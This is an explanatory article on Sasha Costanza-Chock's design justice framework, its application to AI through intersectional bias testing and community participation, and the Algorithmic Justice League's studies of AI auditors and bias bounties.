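# Sasha Costanza-Chock on Design Justice, AI Audits and AI Risk

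## Who is Sasha Costanza-Chock, and what is design justice?

Sasha Costanza-Chock (born 1976) is an American media scholar, designer and activist who studies how social movements use technology and who gets to shape it. Their best-known book is *Design Justice* (2020). Design justice is an approach whose practitioners ask who benefits from a design, whom it harms and who takes part in making it. The term also refers to a network of these practitioners. Supporters of design justice want marginalised communities to lead the work, and they use the word "design" to cover software, buildings, forms and visa rules as well as posters and chairs. Costanza-Chock brought these ideas into debates about artificial intelligence, first as a writer and then as a research director at the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that investigates bias and other harms in AI systems.

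### From protest media to AI

Costanza-Chock came to technology through activism. In the early 2000s they worked with Indymedia, a worldwide network of volunteer journalists who covered protests. They took donated cameras and computers to its collectives in Latin America and learned to develop software along the way. As a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, they worked on VozMob ("Mobile Voices"), a media project that low-wage workers in Los Angeles led and helped to design. They moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011 and from 2012 taught a studio course in which students designed technology with community organisations. Their first book, *Out of the Shadows, Into the Streets*, is a study of media organising in the immigrant rights movement. CoLab Radio's *Sasha Costanza-Chock* dates it to 2014. Their 2018 essay, *Design Justice, A.I., and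 Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, opens with a search at an airport scanner. It won a journal's competition and grew into their 2020 book, *Design Justice*.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League. As a graduate student, she found that face-detection software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, and she later studied such failures systematically. By mid-2020, Costanza-Chock was a senior research fellow at the League, according to *Sasha Costanza-Chock joins the Media Lab and Department of Urban Studies + Planning*, the MIT Media Lab's announcement of their research post at MIT starting 1 July that year. By April 2022, when they appeared on Microsoft's *Just Tech* podcast, they were the League's director of research and design. Their study of AI audits dates from this period.

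Biographies differ on whether Costanza-Chock still works at Northeastern University, where they became an associate professor with a joint appointment in communication studies and design. The Social Science Research Council's *Sasha Costanza-Chock* lists that post alongside a job at One Project, a non-profit that works on new forms of governance and economics. An undated profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists them as a tenured professor at Northeastern. The speaker's biography for Socialism 2026, a conference, omits Northeastern and lists only their job as Head of Research & Sensemaking at One Project and affiliations that sound unpaid, such as the one at Harvard. The 2026 biography is the better guide because it is dated. Costanza-Chock has most likely left Northeastern, though an omission is weaker evidence than an announcement would be.

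### Two ideas from Black feminist thought

Costanza-Chock builds the theory on two concepts that Black feminist scholars developed. The first, intersectionality, is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that people who examine disadvantaged groups one at a time can miss harms to those who belong to more than one. Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, in an article about Black women who had sued their employers for discrimination. In a case against General Motors, the court reasoned that the company hired women, so it did not systematically discriminate by sex, and that it hired Black workers, so the evidence of racial discrimination fell short. But those women were white, and those Black workers were men. A company can hire many women and many Black workers but hardly any Black women, and a court that checks only the two totals will miss this.

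Other courts made the opposite mistake. They allowed Black women to use only statistics about Black women, and the numbers were usually too small to prove anything. Costanza-Chock thinks designers repeat the General Motors error whenever they test a product for fairness by race and by gender separately, but not by both together.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced the term "matrix of domination" in 1990 to describe interlocking systems of power such as racism, sexism and class inequality. Collins holds that these systems give each person some mixture of penalty and privilege. Costanza-Chock uses their own case as an example. When they wrote the book, they had the advantages of being white and holding a faculty post at a famous university, but they also faced transphobia.

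Collins places oppression, and resistance to it, at three levels, and Costanza-Chock sees design operating at each. At the personal level, a sign-up form that offers only "male" and "female" denies some users' identities. At the community level, a platform's moderation rules determine whose speech stays up; the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook's internal guidelines treated white men as a protected category but not Black children. At the institutional level, the rules for allocating visas sort people by wealth and origin, whether a clerk or a computer applies them. Collins's matrix works best as a prompt for asking how design affects people at each level. It doesn't measure oppression or settle how much weight citizenship should have relative to disability.

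### How the network wrote its principles

Costanza-Chock did not coin the term "design justice" and credits the Design Justice Network with its key ideas. The network grew out of a workshop on 21 June 2015 at the Allied Media Conference, a yearly Detroit gathering of activists, artists and technologists. Una Lee, a graphic designer, planned the workshop with Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore, and presented it with the artist and designer Wesley Taylor. The network's *Principles for Design Justice*, a zine (a small self-published magazine) that records the day, lists the thirty participants, who did not include Costanza-Chock. *Design Justice* credits the same thirty with writing the first version of the principles.

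The participants began by taking three Detroit projects with a social purpose and sorting the people in each story into a Venn diagram with three circles: who took part in the design, who benefited and who was harmed. One project was the EMPWR coat, a winter coat for homeless people that turns into a sleeping bag. The group placed homeless Detroiters among both those who benefited and those who were harmed. They gained a warm garment, but the group thought the coat also perpetuated poverty, because it passed for a solution and drew attention away from the causes. That judgement is open to dispute, and someone sleeping outside in January might well care more about the warmth. The group's finding that the people harmed had rarely taken part in the design holds up better.

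About thirty practitioners and organisers met again in June 2016 to rework the draft. In *2016 Network Gathering*, Lee (2016) describes how small groups edited one principle for ten minutes before moving to another, so that three groups edited each one. Costanza-Chock ran a session in which people wrote headlines from an imagined future. The participants also discussed worries about their own approach, for which Lee reports they had no easy answers. They worried that it would take more time and money than ordinary design, that it raised "questions of taste", and that people with no interest in the principles might adopt the name.

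The wording of the Design Justice Network's principles has changed. A version in the network's *Design Justice in Action* (2017) committed designers to "dismantle structures" of domination and to centre the voices "that are most marginalized". The network announced a final text in *Updates* (2018), though it still calls the principles a living document. In the 2018 text, designers "seek liberation from" oppressive systems and centre the people whom a design directly affects. The two versions therefore give different standing to someone like a wealthy homeowner next to a planned shelter, who is directly affected but not marginalised. The preamble softens this difference because it still describes design justice as centring people whom design normally marginalises.

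### What the ten principles require

People and organisations that sign the Design Justice Network's principles take on three broad kinds of commitment. In those concerning authority, signatories agree to centre the voices of people directly affected (principle 2), treat the designer as a facilitator rather than an expert (principle 5), and regard everyone as an expert on their own lived experience (principle 6).

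Other principles concern how signatories work. They expect change to emerge from an accountable, accessible and collaborative process rather than arrive as a finished product at the end (4). They share design knowledge and tools with their communities (7). They look for what already works locally before proposing anything new, and they honour traditional and Indigenous knowledge (10).

The remaining principles set the aims: to sustain and heal communities and seek liberation from oppressive systems (1), to judge a design by its effect on the community rather than by the designer's intentions (3), to work towards results that the community leads and controls (8), and to find non-exploitative solutions that reconnect people with the earth and each other (9).

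A designer who takes these commitments seriously may have to give up a project. In the 2017 zine, the network advises designers to ask whether a community wants them on a project, and to "know when not to design". The principles contain no procedure for deciding who speaks for a community, or what to do when the people most affected want different things.

In an essay for the same zine, Lee contrasted design justice with "design for good", the design industry's name for charitable or socially useful work. She objects that the industry means work done by "well intentioned people with more power upon those with less". A studio can win a prize for such work and keep branding petroleum companies. Lee then compares the two approaches in pairs of statements. Under "good", designers should have empathy with people who face a problem, while under "just" they must listen to those people and believe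 them. Under "good", a designer uses diverse images, while under "just" the people in the images decide how to represent themselves. Each pair moves a decision from the designer to someone else, so a kind, competent and useful project can still fall short if the designer keeps those decisions.

The Design Justice Network has grown since the workshop. Costanza-Chock counted more than three hundred signatories when they wrote the book, and the network now reports thousands, as well as hundreds of members. Costanza-Chock sits on its steering committee, which makes decisions by consensus when possible.

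### How an object can serve one group and fail another

In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock turns this body of practice into a theory of how design distributes benefits and burdens among groups of people. They acknowledge a manuscript reviewer's point that it is awkward for a single author to lay down a framework while claiming to amplify what a movement already knows. The book found readers outside activism and won the Engineering & Technology category of the 2021 PROSE Awards for scholarly publishing. Some accounts list it only as a finalist. The Association of American Publishers (2021), which runs the awards, first named it one of two finalists, and PROSE Awards' *2021 Winners* (2021) then listed it as the winner.

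The opening chapter is about the values that designers build into objects. Its main concept is the "affordance", a term the cognitive scientist Donald Norman popularized among designers for the properties of a thing that determine how someone could use it. A chair affords sitting and a button affords pressing. Costanza-Chock objects that Norman's classic textbook, *The Design of Everyday Things*, almost entirely ignores race, class, gender and disability, as if an object afforded the same thing to everybody. They distinguish two ways in which an object may not afford everybody the same thing.

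A person may be unable to perceive an affordance, or may perceive it but be unable to use it. The floppy-disk icon for "save" means nothing to someone who has never seen a floppy disk, and a deaf user can't hear a sound alert. Someone in a wheelchair knows what stairs are for but can't use them.

Designers also build in "disaffordances", features that block an action, as a lock does. The philosopher D. E. Wittkower uses "dysaffordance" for a kind of disaffordance that makes some people misidentify themselves before they can proceed. For example, most passengers can quickly complete an airline booking form that accepts only "male" or "female", but a nonbinary passenger has to give a false answer or go without the ticket. The form demeans some passengers even when it works as designed.

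Every design fits some bodies better than others, so a poor fit is not enough to make a design unjust. Costanza-Chock gives the example of a small child struggling with a vertical door handle at adult chest height, but does not suggest that there is one correct door. Their test is whether a design disproportionately reduces the opportunities of groups that already face oppression while improving those of dominant groups, whether or not anyone intended that result. One of their examples, taken from the journalist Soraya Chemaly, is an artificial heart that fitted 86% of men's chests but only 20% of women's. The manufacturer had no plans for a smaller model, citing the investment it would need.

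The sociologist Ruha Benjamin gives another example. Makers of the spirometer, which measures lung capacity, built in a "race correction" because early lung specialists believed that capacity differed by race. When fifteen thousand asbestos workers sued their employer in 1999, the correction meant that Black workers had to show worse lung function than white workers to qualify for compensation.

The focus on outcomes also lets Costanza-Chock avoid taking sides in a well-known dispute. The political theorist Langdon Winner described low bridges on the roads to New York's beaches as racism built into infrastructure, because they kept out buses. Other scholars doubt that the planner, Robert Moses, had that motive, or that the bridges stopped any buses. Costanza-Chock reports these doubts, but the argument for design justice does not depend on Winner's account. The test is hard to apply in practice,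 though, because designers need to know how a product performs for each group and for combinations of groups, and few collect such figures.

### Who designs, who gets the credit, and where

The next chapter is about who does design work. Technology companies usually answer criticism on this point by promising to hire a more diverse staff. Costanza-Chock supports fair hiring but also wants the people a product affects most to lead the design process and own the result. They borrow a slogan from disability activists, "nothing about us without us". Costanza-Chock's reasons are ethical and also practical, since people who live with a problem know things about it that outsiders would be very unlikely to think of. The chapter also draws on *#MoreThanCode*, a study by a team that included Costanza-Chock. The study is based on more than a hundred interviews and eleven focus groups with people who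 build technology for social causes in the United States.

Credit is a benefit too, and Costanza-Chock thinks designers distribute it badly. Some of the developers involved in Twitter say it was modeled on TXTMob, a text-message tool that anarchist activists built to keep protesters ahead of the police at the 2004 Republican convention in New York. The familiar story instead credits a founder's brilliant idea.

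The same chapter discusses how institutions frame problems. Sponsors who set designers a "challenge" often leave out the history, inequality and local resistance that explain why the problem exists. Asking residents to comment on prototypes comes too late to fix that. Costanza-Chock wants communities to lead in defining the problem from the start, and designers to build on what a community already has instead of starting from what it lacks.

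For similar reasons, Costanza-Chock thinks it matters where design happens. They trace how hacklabs, shared workshops which some scholars say began as political spaces, drifted towards start-up culture, and they ask what hackathons (short, intense design events) achieve. Costanza-Chock points to alternatives such as the "DiscoTechs" of the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition and a hackathon on redesigning the breast pump. They welcome more varied participants but think these places also need to restore their ties to social movements.

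The chapter on teaching combines the popular education of Paulo Freire and bell hooks, who saw learning as a route to liberation, with lessons from six years of the MIT studio course. It raises the question of whether computing education should aim "to make all people good coders, or to make all coders good people." In the closing pages, Costanza-Chock discusses technology workers who refuse to build certain systems and admits to a tension between a just process and a just outcome.

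An outline that Costanza-Chock published in the 2017 zine also had a part on who owns and profits from digital platforms, which proposed that workers should own them through cooperatives. The finished book covers that argument only in some reflections near the end, but ownership became central to what Costanza-Chock later wrote at One Project about AI.

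## What does design justice ask of AI systems?

Costanza-Chock applied design justice to AI in their 2018 essay, *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, and developed the argument in the book and in later talks. They ask developers to test a system on combinations of groups, such as Black women, as well as on each group separately. Their larger demand is that the people an AI system will affect should help choose the problem it addresses and be able to stop it from being built.

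### The airport scanner

In June 2017 Costanza-Chock, who is transgender and nonbinary, joined the security line at Detroit's airport expecting the body scanner to flag them. The scanner used millimetre waves to measure the contours of a passenger's body. An officer first looked at the passenger and selected "male" or "female" on a screen. The software then compared the scan with a statistical norm for that sex and highlighted any part of the body that differed from it. The officer selected "female", and the software highlighted Costanza-Chock's groin. If the officer had selected "male", it would have highlighted their chest.

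A highlight meant a hand search, and the rules required an officer of the same gender as the passenger. Asked whether they were a man or a woman, Costanza-Chock's honest answer would have been "neither", which the rules did not allow. A male officer said he would do the search and walked over. Costanza-Chock objected, and a female officer did it instead, in front of a line of curious travellers.

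The officer's choice, the norm and the search all relied on the assumption that everyone is either male or female. The scanner would have flagged Costanza-Chock whichever option the officer chose on the screen. A more precise scanner would not have helped, since this one may well have measured their body correctly.

The story is weaker as evidence of how often this happened, because Costanza-Chock gives no figures for how often scanners flagged transgender passengers or anyone else. They also cite no technical documentation for their account of how the manufacturer built the norms. In *Design Justice* they add reports of other passengers who are searched disproportionately, including Black women whose hair officers search, Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads, and disabled people with prostheses. These reports make a pattern more plausible, but they don't include rates.

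Costanza-Chock later drew a stronger lesson from the scanner. In *Designing AI with Justice*, a May 2019 talk published in Public Books, they argue that more inclusive data cannot fix systems like airport security, because colonisers imposed the two-gender model by violence over hundreds of years. Better data may not fix the prejudice, but it is less clear that the scanner can't be fixed. Software without separate male and female norms might spare many people a search even if the prejudice persisted, though it might also raise more false alarms or miss more weapons. The example is a good reason to question a system's categories before collecting more data to fill them, but it doesn't show that technical repairs are futile.

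Costanza-Chock wrote the essay in reply to Joi Ito's manifesto "Resisting Reduction", which gave its name to an issue of the *Journal of Design and Science*. Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, worried that people were building AI to maximise efficiency and profit, and urged them to examine their systems' "fitness functions", the measures of success the systems are built to pursue. Costanza-Chock shared the worry but thought that blaming capitalism alone was also reductive, because class inequality works together with racism and sexism. They also doubted that the main danger was a "Singularity", a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and thought AI was far more likely to erase people on the margins through thousands of small daily interactions like the one at the airport.

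### Why testing one group at a time is not enough

In 2018, most researchers who audited AI systems for bias compared error rates by race or by gender, but not by both at once. Costanza-Chock calls this a single-axis audit. Their main example of a better method is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female.

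Buolamwini first had to create a test set with a wide enough range of skin tones, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program mislabelled 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, the highest rate among the programs tested, while no program mislabelled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's program mislabelled 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, so an audit by gender or skin tone alone would have found a problem but understated it. These figures describe products from 2018. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock cites later research by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, who found that companies improved their products after public audits of this kind.

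Single-axis tests can also miss a failure completely. Suppose that an employer's software screens 2,900 qualified applicants and wrongly rejects 290 of them. In this invented example, the wrongful rejections fall as follows:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| White applicants | 20 of 400 (5%) | 220 of 2,000 (11%) | 240 of 2,400 (10%) |
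| Total | 50 of 500 (10%) | 240 of 2,400 (10%) | 290 of 2,900 (10%) |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds that the software wrongly rejects 10% of Black applicants, 10% of white applicants, 10% of women and 10% of men. Yet it wrongly rejects 30% of Black women. The separate checks don't show this because lower error rates for Black men and white women bring the averages down.

Ordinary product tests can fail in the same way. *Design Justice* gives the example of a soap dispenser that passes if it works more than 95% of the time for an unspecified "user". A dispenser could pass at 96% even if it never worked for the 4% of testers with the darkest skin.

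Intersectional testing takes more work, because each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 groups, some of them tiny. If a system has a true error rate of 10%, a test on 25 people could easily show a rate anywhere between zero and 20%. Small numbers were also why Black women lost some of the cases that Crenshaw described. Costanza-Chock acknowledges the extra time and cost, but expects that most people who want to correct bias would agree to cover at least the categories that US antidiscrimination law protects.

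*Gender Shades* also illustrates a limit of intersectional testing. The programs classified every face as male or female, so a version that made no mistakes in any of the four groups would still have misclassified Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock treats better testing as only part of what justice requires and cites the researcher Os Keyes, who objects to building the gender binary into data at all.

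### When to repair a system and when to refuse it

*Design Justice* uses the example of a university admissions program to distinguish fairness from what Costanza-Chock calls algorithmic justice. To test for fairness, an auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for, say, the applicant's gender, and checks whether the program makes the same recommendation for both. An intersectional test varies several characteristics together. But a program can pass and still admit few people from a group that had worse schools, because the auditor never asks why real applications differ.

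For algorithmic justice, the designers must first decide what distribution of places would be just. They might want students who mirror the general population, or a larger share for groups that the university used to exclude. As a thought experiment, Costanza-Chock imagines a program that makes up for a century of exclusion by admitting a class of only women of colour. They concede that such an approach would often break US antidiscrimination law. It also leaves open which of today's applicants should bear the burden of correcting the exclusion, and people who agree that the exclusion was unjust can still disagree about that.

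Costanza-Chock thinks some systems aren't worth repairing. On Microsoft's podcast in 2022, they compared software that diagnoses skin conditions with software that scores defendants before trial. The diagnostic tools worked better on white skin because the training images underrepresented other skin types. Costanza-Chock would collect better images, because an accurate app could catch cancers early and would not rule out providing free dermatologists in every community.

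Costanza-Chock takes the opposite view of pretrial risk scores. One such tool overestimated how often Black defendants would reoffend and underestimated it for white defendants. Some researchers want to correct the bias, but Costanza-Chock would rather courts detained very few people before trial and had judges make those decisions without a score. Costanza-Chock asks whether a better version of the system is compatible with the larger change they want, in this case the abolition of prisons. Someone who doesn't share that aim could conclude from the same evidence that a more accurate score would help get people released.

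Costanza-Chock treats consent as a separate question. They argue that an authority does a kind of harm by imposing a system on people who don't want it, even if the system is accurate and equitable. This is why they care so much about who takes part and when. In the Public Books talk, they showed two diagrams of a design process, one with technical experts at the centre and the people affected at the edge, and another with the affected people at the centre and experts supporting them. Costanza-Chock wanted those people to have "governing power" over the design, more than a chance to comment.

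Costanza-Chock told the audience, "I am not ready to give up on machine learning," and suggested an AI-powered X-ray system as something that people might build in this way. But they also praised more than 180 residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who were fighting their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance. Costanza-Chock supported the residents' refusal even though, by their own account, nobody yet knew how the new system would be unfair.

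Early involvement can also stop a team from building the wrong thing. In *#MoreThanCode*, the interview study that Costanza-Chock draws on in *Design Justice*, a researcher describes an iPad tool that elderly people were supposed to use to assess themselves. It "completely failed", and a paper brochure did much better. Stories like this make the idea plausible, but the interviewees chose which failures to describe, and the study doesn't compare projects with and without early participation.

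### Who has applied the framework to AI

Mary Gray, the anthropologist who hosts Microsoft's podcast, credits Costanza-Chock with bringing Patricia Hill Collins's work into Gray's computer science circles. Several recent papers show how AI researchers use the framework.

For *AMINA* (2026), researchers designed an AI assistant with immigrant non-profits, then built and evaluated a prototype. They used the design sessions both to learn what staff and organisers needed and to give them authority over the design. They also noticed that making the organisations' informal work visible to software is risky, because it can bring surveillance as well as recognition.

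*The urban right to AI* (2026), a work on AI in public space, argues that planners must define participation as power over decisions. It proposes a process that gives people a say at each stage where officials make, change or might break a commitment. In *Resistance Technologies* (2025), design justice is mainly a way to judge whether a design reduces or reproduces inequality, and it does not prescribe a single method.

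*AI for Abolition?* (2025) takes an approach close to that of design justice, whether or not it draws on Costanza-Chock's work. The researchers worked with practitioners of restorative justice, who try to repair harm instead of punishing people, on a framework for evaluating large language models. Most communities couldn't build such a model themselves, but they can set the standards it must meet for them to accept it.

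All this is academic work, and published participatory projects usually fall well short of what Costanza-Chock wants. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. Every project let participants influence the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the model, such as its objectives or decision threshold, and only 8 asked them to help shape the system's scope and purpose. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

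None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. A project whose participants rejected AI would probably never have become a paper about designing an AI system. The low figures for purpose and for long-term involvement are harder to attribute to this selection.

### Criticisms and replies

Reviewers of the book have complained about its language. Eden (2023), in *Book Review*, found little to disagree with but called some of the vocabulary "very exclusionary" and had to consult the glossary more than once. Waber, in *Ben Waber reviewed Design Justice by Sasha Costanza-Chock*, thought the criticism of ordinary design compelling but felt that shifting philosophical terms obscured it. In Baker, Bunting and Krishna's *Collaborative Book Review*, an interview from June 2022, Costanza-Chock says they tried to define specialist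 terms plainly and that many readers have thanked them for it. The complaint is still awkward for a book about opening design to non-experts.

A more serious worry is that companies will use participation as cover, which Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They note that millions of people already take part in machine learning by labelling images or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often unpaid or without knowing it. Companies also hold consultations that leave their plans unchanged. Sloane and colleagues count design justice among the better, long-term forms of partnership, but say that in a corporate setting it is almost "an oxymoron", because companies depend on extracting value from people. They warn that firms may adopt the language of design justice without its practices.

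Costanza-Chock agrees with much of this. On Microsoft's podcast they describe consultants who run a few workshops in a community, take the ideas back to headquarters and help sell the resulting product to the same people. Costanza-Chock now rarely uses the word "codesign" for their own work, partly because it also covers this practice. As a safeguard, they tell Baker and colleagues that designers and community groups should sign a plain-language agreement before they start, covering who makes decisions, who will own and maintain the result, and who gets credit. A community group can hold a company to a signed agreement, but a company that wants only the appearance of participation can refuse to sign.

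Some researchers defend modest participation. One person Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. But it could be worse than nothing if a company presents those two hours as the community's approval.

Other projects replace participants with stand-ins, including models that people train to make decisions on their behalf. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock objects to an older stand-in, the fictional user profile, because designers often fill it with their own assumptions. Costanza-Chock also reports that a review of the evidence discredited exercises in which non-disabled designers spend time in a wheelchair. These designers lack the skills that disabled people develop, so they overestimate how much a disability limits people. A designer who asks a language model to play the user runs a similar risk.

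Participation also takes money and time, and it is hard to reconcile with how software companies grow. Sloane and colleagues explain that a company profits by taking one product to many places at little extra cost, but it has to build a new partnership with people in each place. Several of Delgado's interviewees blamed deadlines and short-term funding. One added that participants can't attend every meeting because they have lives of their own.

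Costanza-Chock replies in *Design Justice* that a team can use this approach quickly or slowly, like any other, and that it will become easier as people develop tools for it. The approach also doesn't require everyone to vote on everything, since a team can delegate tasks to its most skilled members. Costanza-Chock admits that an inclusive process may still produce something useless, and that a process that excludes people may produce something they love.

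These replies are persuasive for a clinic's diagnostic app or a landlord's door camera, where it is fairly clear who will live with the result. They are less persuasive for a general-purpose language model, which people in many countries use for purposes its developers never planned, so no single community could lead its design. A school or a clinic could still decide with its own community whether to use the model, but by then the developers would have made most of the important choices.

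Even in a local project, someone has to speak for the community. Costanza-Chock recommends working with existing organisations that marginalised people lead and can hold to account. In a project on gentrification, for example, designers might interview landlords, officials and new residents, but would work under the leadership of groups that represent the people rising rents are driving out. This is more practical than trying to consult everybody. But organisations have funders and political commitments, and many residents don't belong to one. Costanza-Chock offers no method for checking whether an organisation's leaders want what local residents want.

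People in the same community may also disagree. Costanza-Chock acknowledges that every design favours someone, and says that if women prefer one version of an app and men prefer another, the team has to decide whose preference counts. *Equitable Inequity in Design Justice*, a HASTAC review, treats this choice as central to the approach, arguing that designers have always put some groups first and should now deliberately do so for marginalised ones. This gives designers no guidance when the groups that disagree are both marginalised.

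Costanza-Chock tells Baker and colleagues that groups with different interests can form a coalition around the goals they share. For example, elderly tenants who fear break-ins might want facial recognition at the door, while young Black tenants who fear false matches might oppose it. Both groups might accept a doorman or a better lock instead. If they can't find a compromise, a signed agreement can specify who decides, but some tenants will still have to live with a camera they fear or a door they think is unsafe.

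## What did the studies of AI audits and bias bounties find?

At the Algorithmic Justice League, Costanza-Chock studied what outsiders can do about an AI system that a company has already built. Much of this work concerned AI audits, in which an auditor evaluates a system against stated criteria and reports the findings to its owner, the public or a regulator. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people who audit AI systems or work on closely related problems. Almost all of them wanted the law to require audits. Most of the auditors also said that the companies they audited had not committed to fixing the problems they found.

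The League's page for the study lists three authors, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini. A later version (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) lists five, including Emma Harvey and Martha Czernuszenko.

### Who carries out an audit

A company's own staff carry out first-party audits. They have the best access to its code and data and the best chance of getting problems fixed, but companies rarely publish the results. One internal review did make headlines in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after reviewers found that it discriminated against women.

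In a second-party audit, a company pays a contractor to do the audit. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, audited the software that pymetrics sells for screening job applicants. They examined the code and tested it on deliberately biased data, then published their methods and results. Many researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, which also screens job applicants, hired data scientist Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

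Outsiders with no contract carry out third-party audits. Examples include *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's analysis of racial bias in the risk scores that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Outsiders can publish whatever they find, but they usually have to collect their own data. One journalist told the researchers that this meant copying it from websites and risking prosecution under US computer-fraud law.

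The EU requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits, but *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes those auditors as internal rather than third-party because they have a contract with the platform. The contract gives the company some control over the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and co-authors, 2022) points to cases in other fields where companies compromised auditors by choosing, paying or employing them.

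### What auditors told the researchers

For the survey, Costanza-Chock's team catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing or closely related work. They interviewed 10 leading figures, sent a questionnaire to contacts at all 189 organisations, and received 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit themselves, and the others were mostly researchers and advocates.

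Of the respondents, 95% wanted audits to be legally required (53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for every system). Most (82%) supported some form of mandatory disclosure, but they disagreed about whether companies should release everything or only key figures. Few auditors disclosed anything themselves. Of the 43 who were asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements, and O'Neil said clients would not hire an auditor who demanded disclosure.

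Auditors also had little power to get problems fixed. Of 43 auditors, 28 (65%) lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) lacked the power to require changes before the system went into use. About 80% of auditors had recommended changes that companies did not make. Many companies avoid audits altogether. Interviewees gave fear of liability as one reason, and a company can say it didn't know about discrimination in its software if it has never measured it.

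The survey also suggests that auditors were far from doing the intersectional testing Costanza-Chock wants. About 65% said they tested combinations of characteristics, but very few shared examples that would let the researchers check. Age, race and sex were the only protected characteristics that more than half of the auditors considered. Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, worried that correcting an algorithm for combinations of groups might itself violate US discrimination law.

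Of 46 auditors, 19 (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documents showing that they had done so. An internal audit lead at a social media company recalled design workshops full of sticky notes and said, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code." However, the survey was anonymous, and linking to their own work would often have identified the auditors. The counts of two auditors who documented participation and four who shared results are therefore minimums.

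Auditors can also learn from affected people through harm incident reports, which record harm that a deployed system did to someone so that others can respond. About a third of the 46 auditors either did not know of such reporting or did not include it in their audits. Another 30% considered the reports but didn't treat them as critical. One interviewee said their company had a reporting system but nobody used it.

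Costanza-Chock co-led a project at the Algorithmic Justice League, which planned to prototype ways of sending each report to someone who could act on it, such as a lawyer, a journalist or a community organiser. One of the League's examples is a tenant locked out of their home by facial recognition software.

### The six recommendations and their support

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six policy recommendations. Part of the evidence for them comes from a question in which respondents ranked 13 possible regulations.

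| Recommendation | Support in the survey |
|---|---|
| Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards | 95% wanted mandatory audits; ranked first of 13 |
| Notify people when an algorithm makes decisions about them | Ranked second |
| Require disclosure of key findings for peer review | 82% wanted some mandatory disclosure |
| Consider real-world harm, including through standard harm incident reports | Incident reporting ranked third |
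| Directly involve the people most likely to be harmed | 19 of 46 auditors called this critical |
| Evaluate auditors formally and consider accrediting them | Accreditation was among the three lowest-ranked options; 75 respondents put it last |

The researchers describe the first four as broadly supported and the last two as more controversial. Auditors were less ready to adopt the fifth, which is the closest to design justice and so the part of the programme that Costanza-Chock cares about most. The researchers had their own doubts about accreditation, which could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. They included it because many auditors worried about shoddy work by their peers.

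Auditors stand to gain from a law that forces companies to buy audits, but self-interest can't fully explain the 95%, because respondents who had never done an audit also overwhelmingly agreed. However, the researchers recruited everyone through organisations connected with auditing, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public or the companies paying for audits would want. The respondents were also concentrated in the US, the UK and the EU (at least 124 of 152), and the researchers heard from only one auditor each in Africa, Asia and South America.

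### Paying outsiders to find harm

In a "bug bounty", a company invites outsiders to look for security flaws in its software. It says which systems they may examine, checks their reports, and pays for the valid ones. Hundreds of organisations do this, often through platforms such as HackerOne. A bias bounty applies the same idea to harmful bias. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a League report from January 2022, Kenway, François, Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked whether this would work. They reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners, including HackerOne's chief executive and the researchers who ran the Hack the Pentagon programme.

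Some features of bug bounties can be applied to algorithmic harm. Companies had already paid outsiders to report problems other than security flaws. Google and Facebook rewarded reports of data abuse, and Rockstar Games rewarded people who found errors in the software that flags cheating players. Bounty platforms also train newcomers and encourage them to share tools, and Kenway and colleagues think that people who investigate algorithmic harm need similar support.

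Other features transfer badly. A security team can often confirm a flaw by reproducing the attack, then patch the code. If someone reports that a system demeans them, the company may have to decide whose judgement counts and whether to keep the product at all. Kenway and colleagues say companies need internal "digestive systems" to assess such reports and act on them. They also warn against favouring technical skill so heavily that community advocates can't take part.

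Pay and secrecy are problems even in security bounties. Bounty hunters may earn nothing for their work, and Ellis and Stevens warn in *Bounty Everything* that badly designed programmes can come to depend on a worldwide pool of insecure workers. The company can usually keep a report private, and Kenway and colleagues found that bounty platforms tend to favour companies because of how the platforms make money. Kenway's group wants fair pay, some guaranteed public disclosure and more protection for researchers who investigate without an invitation.

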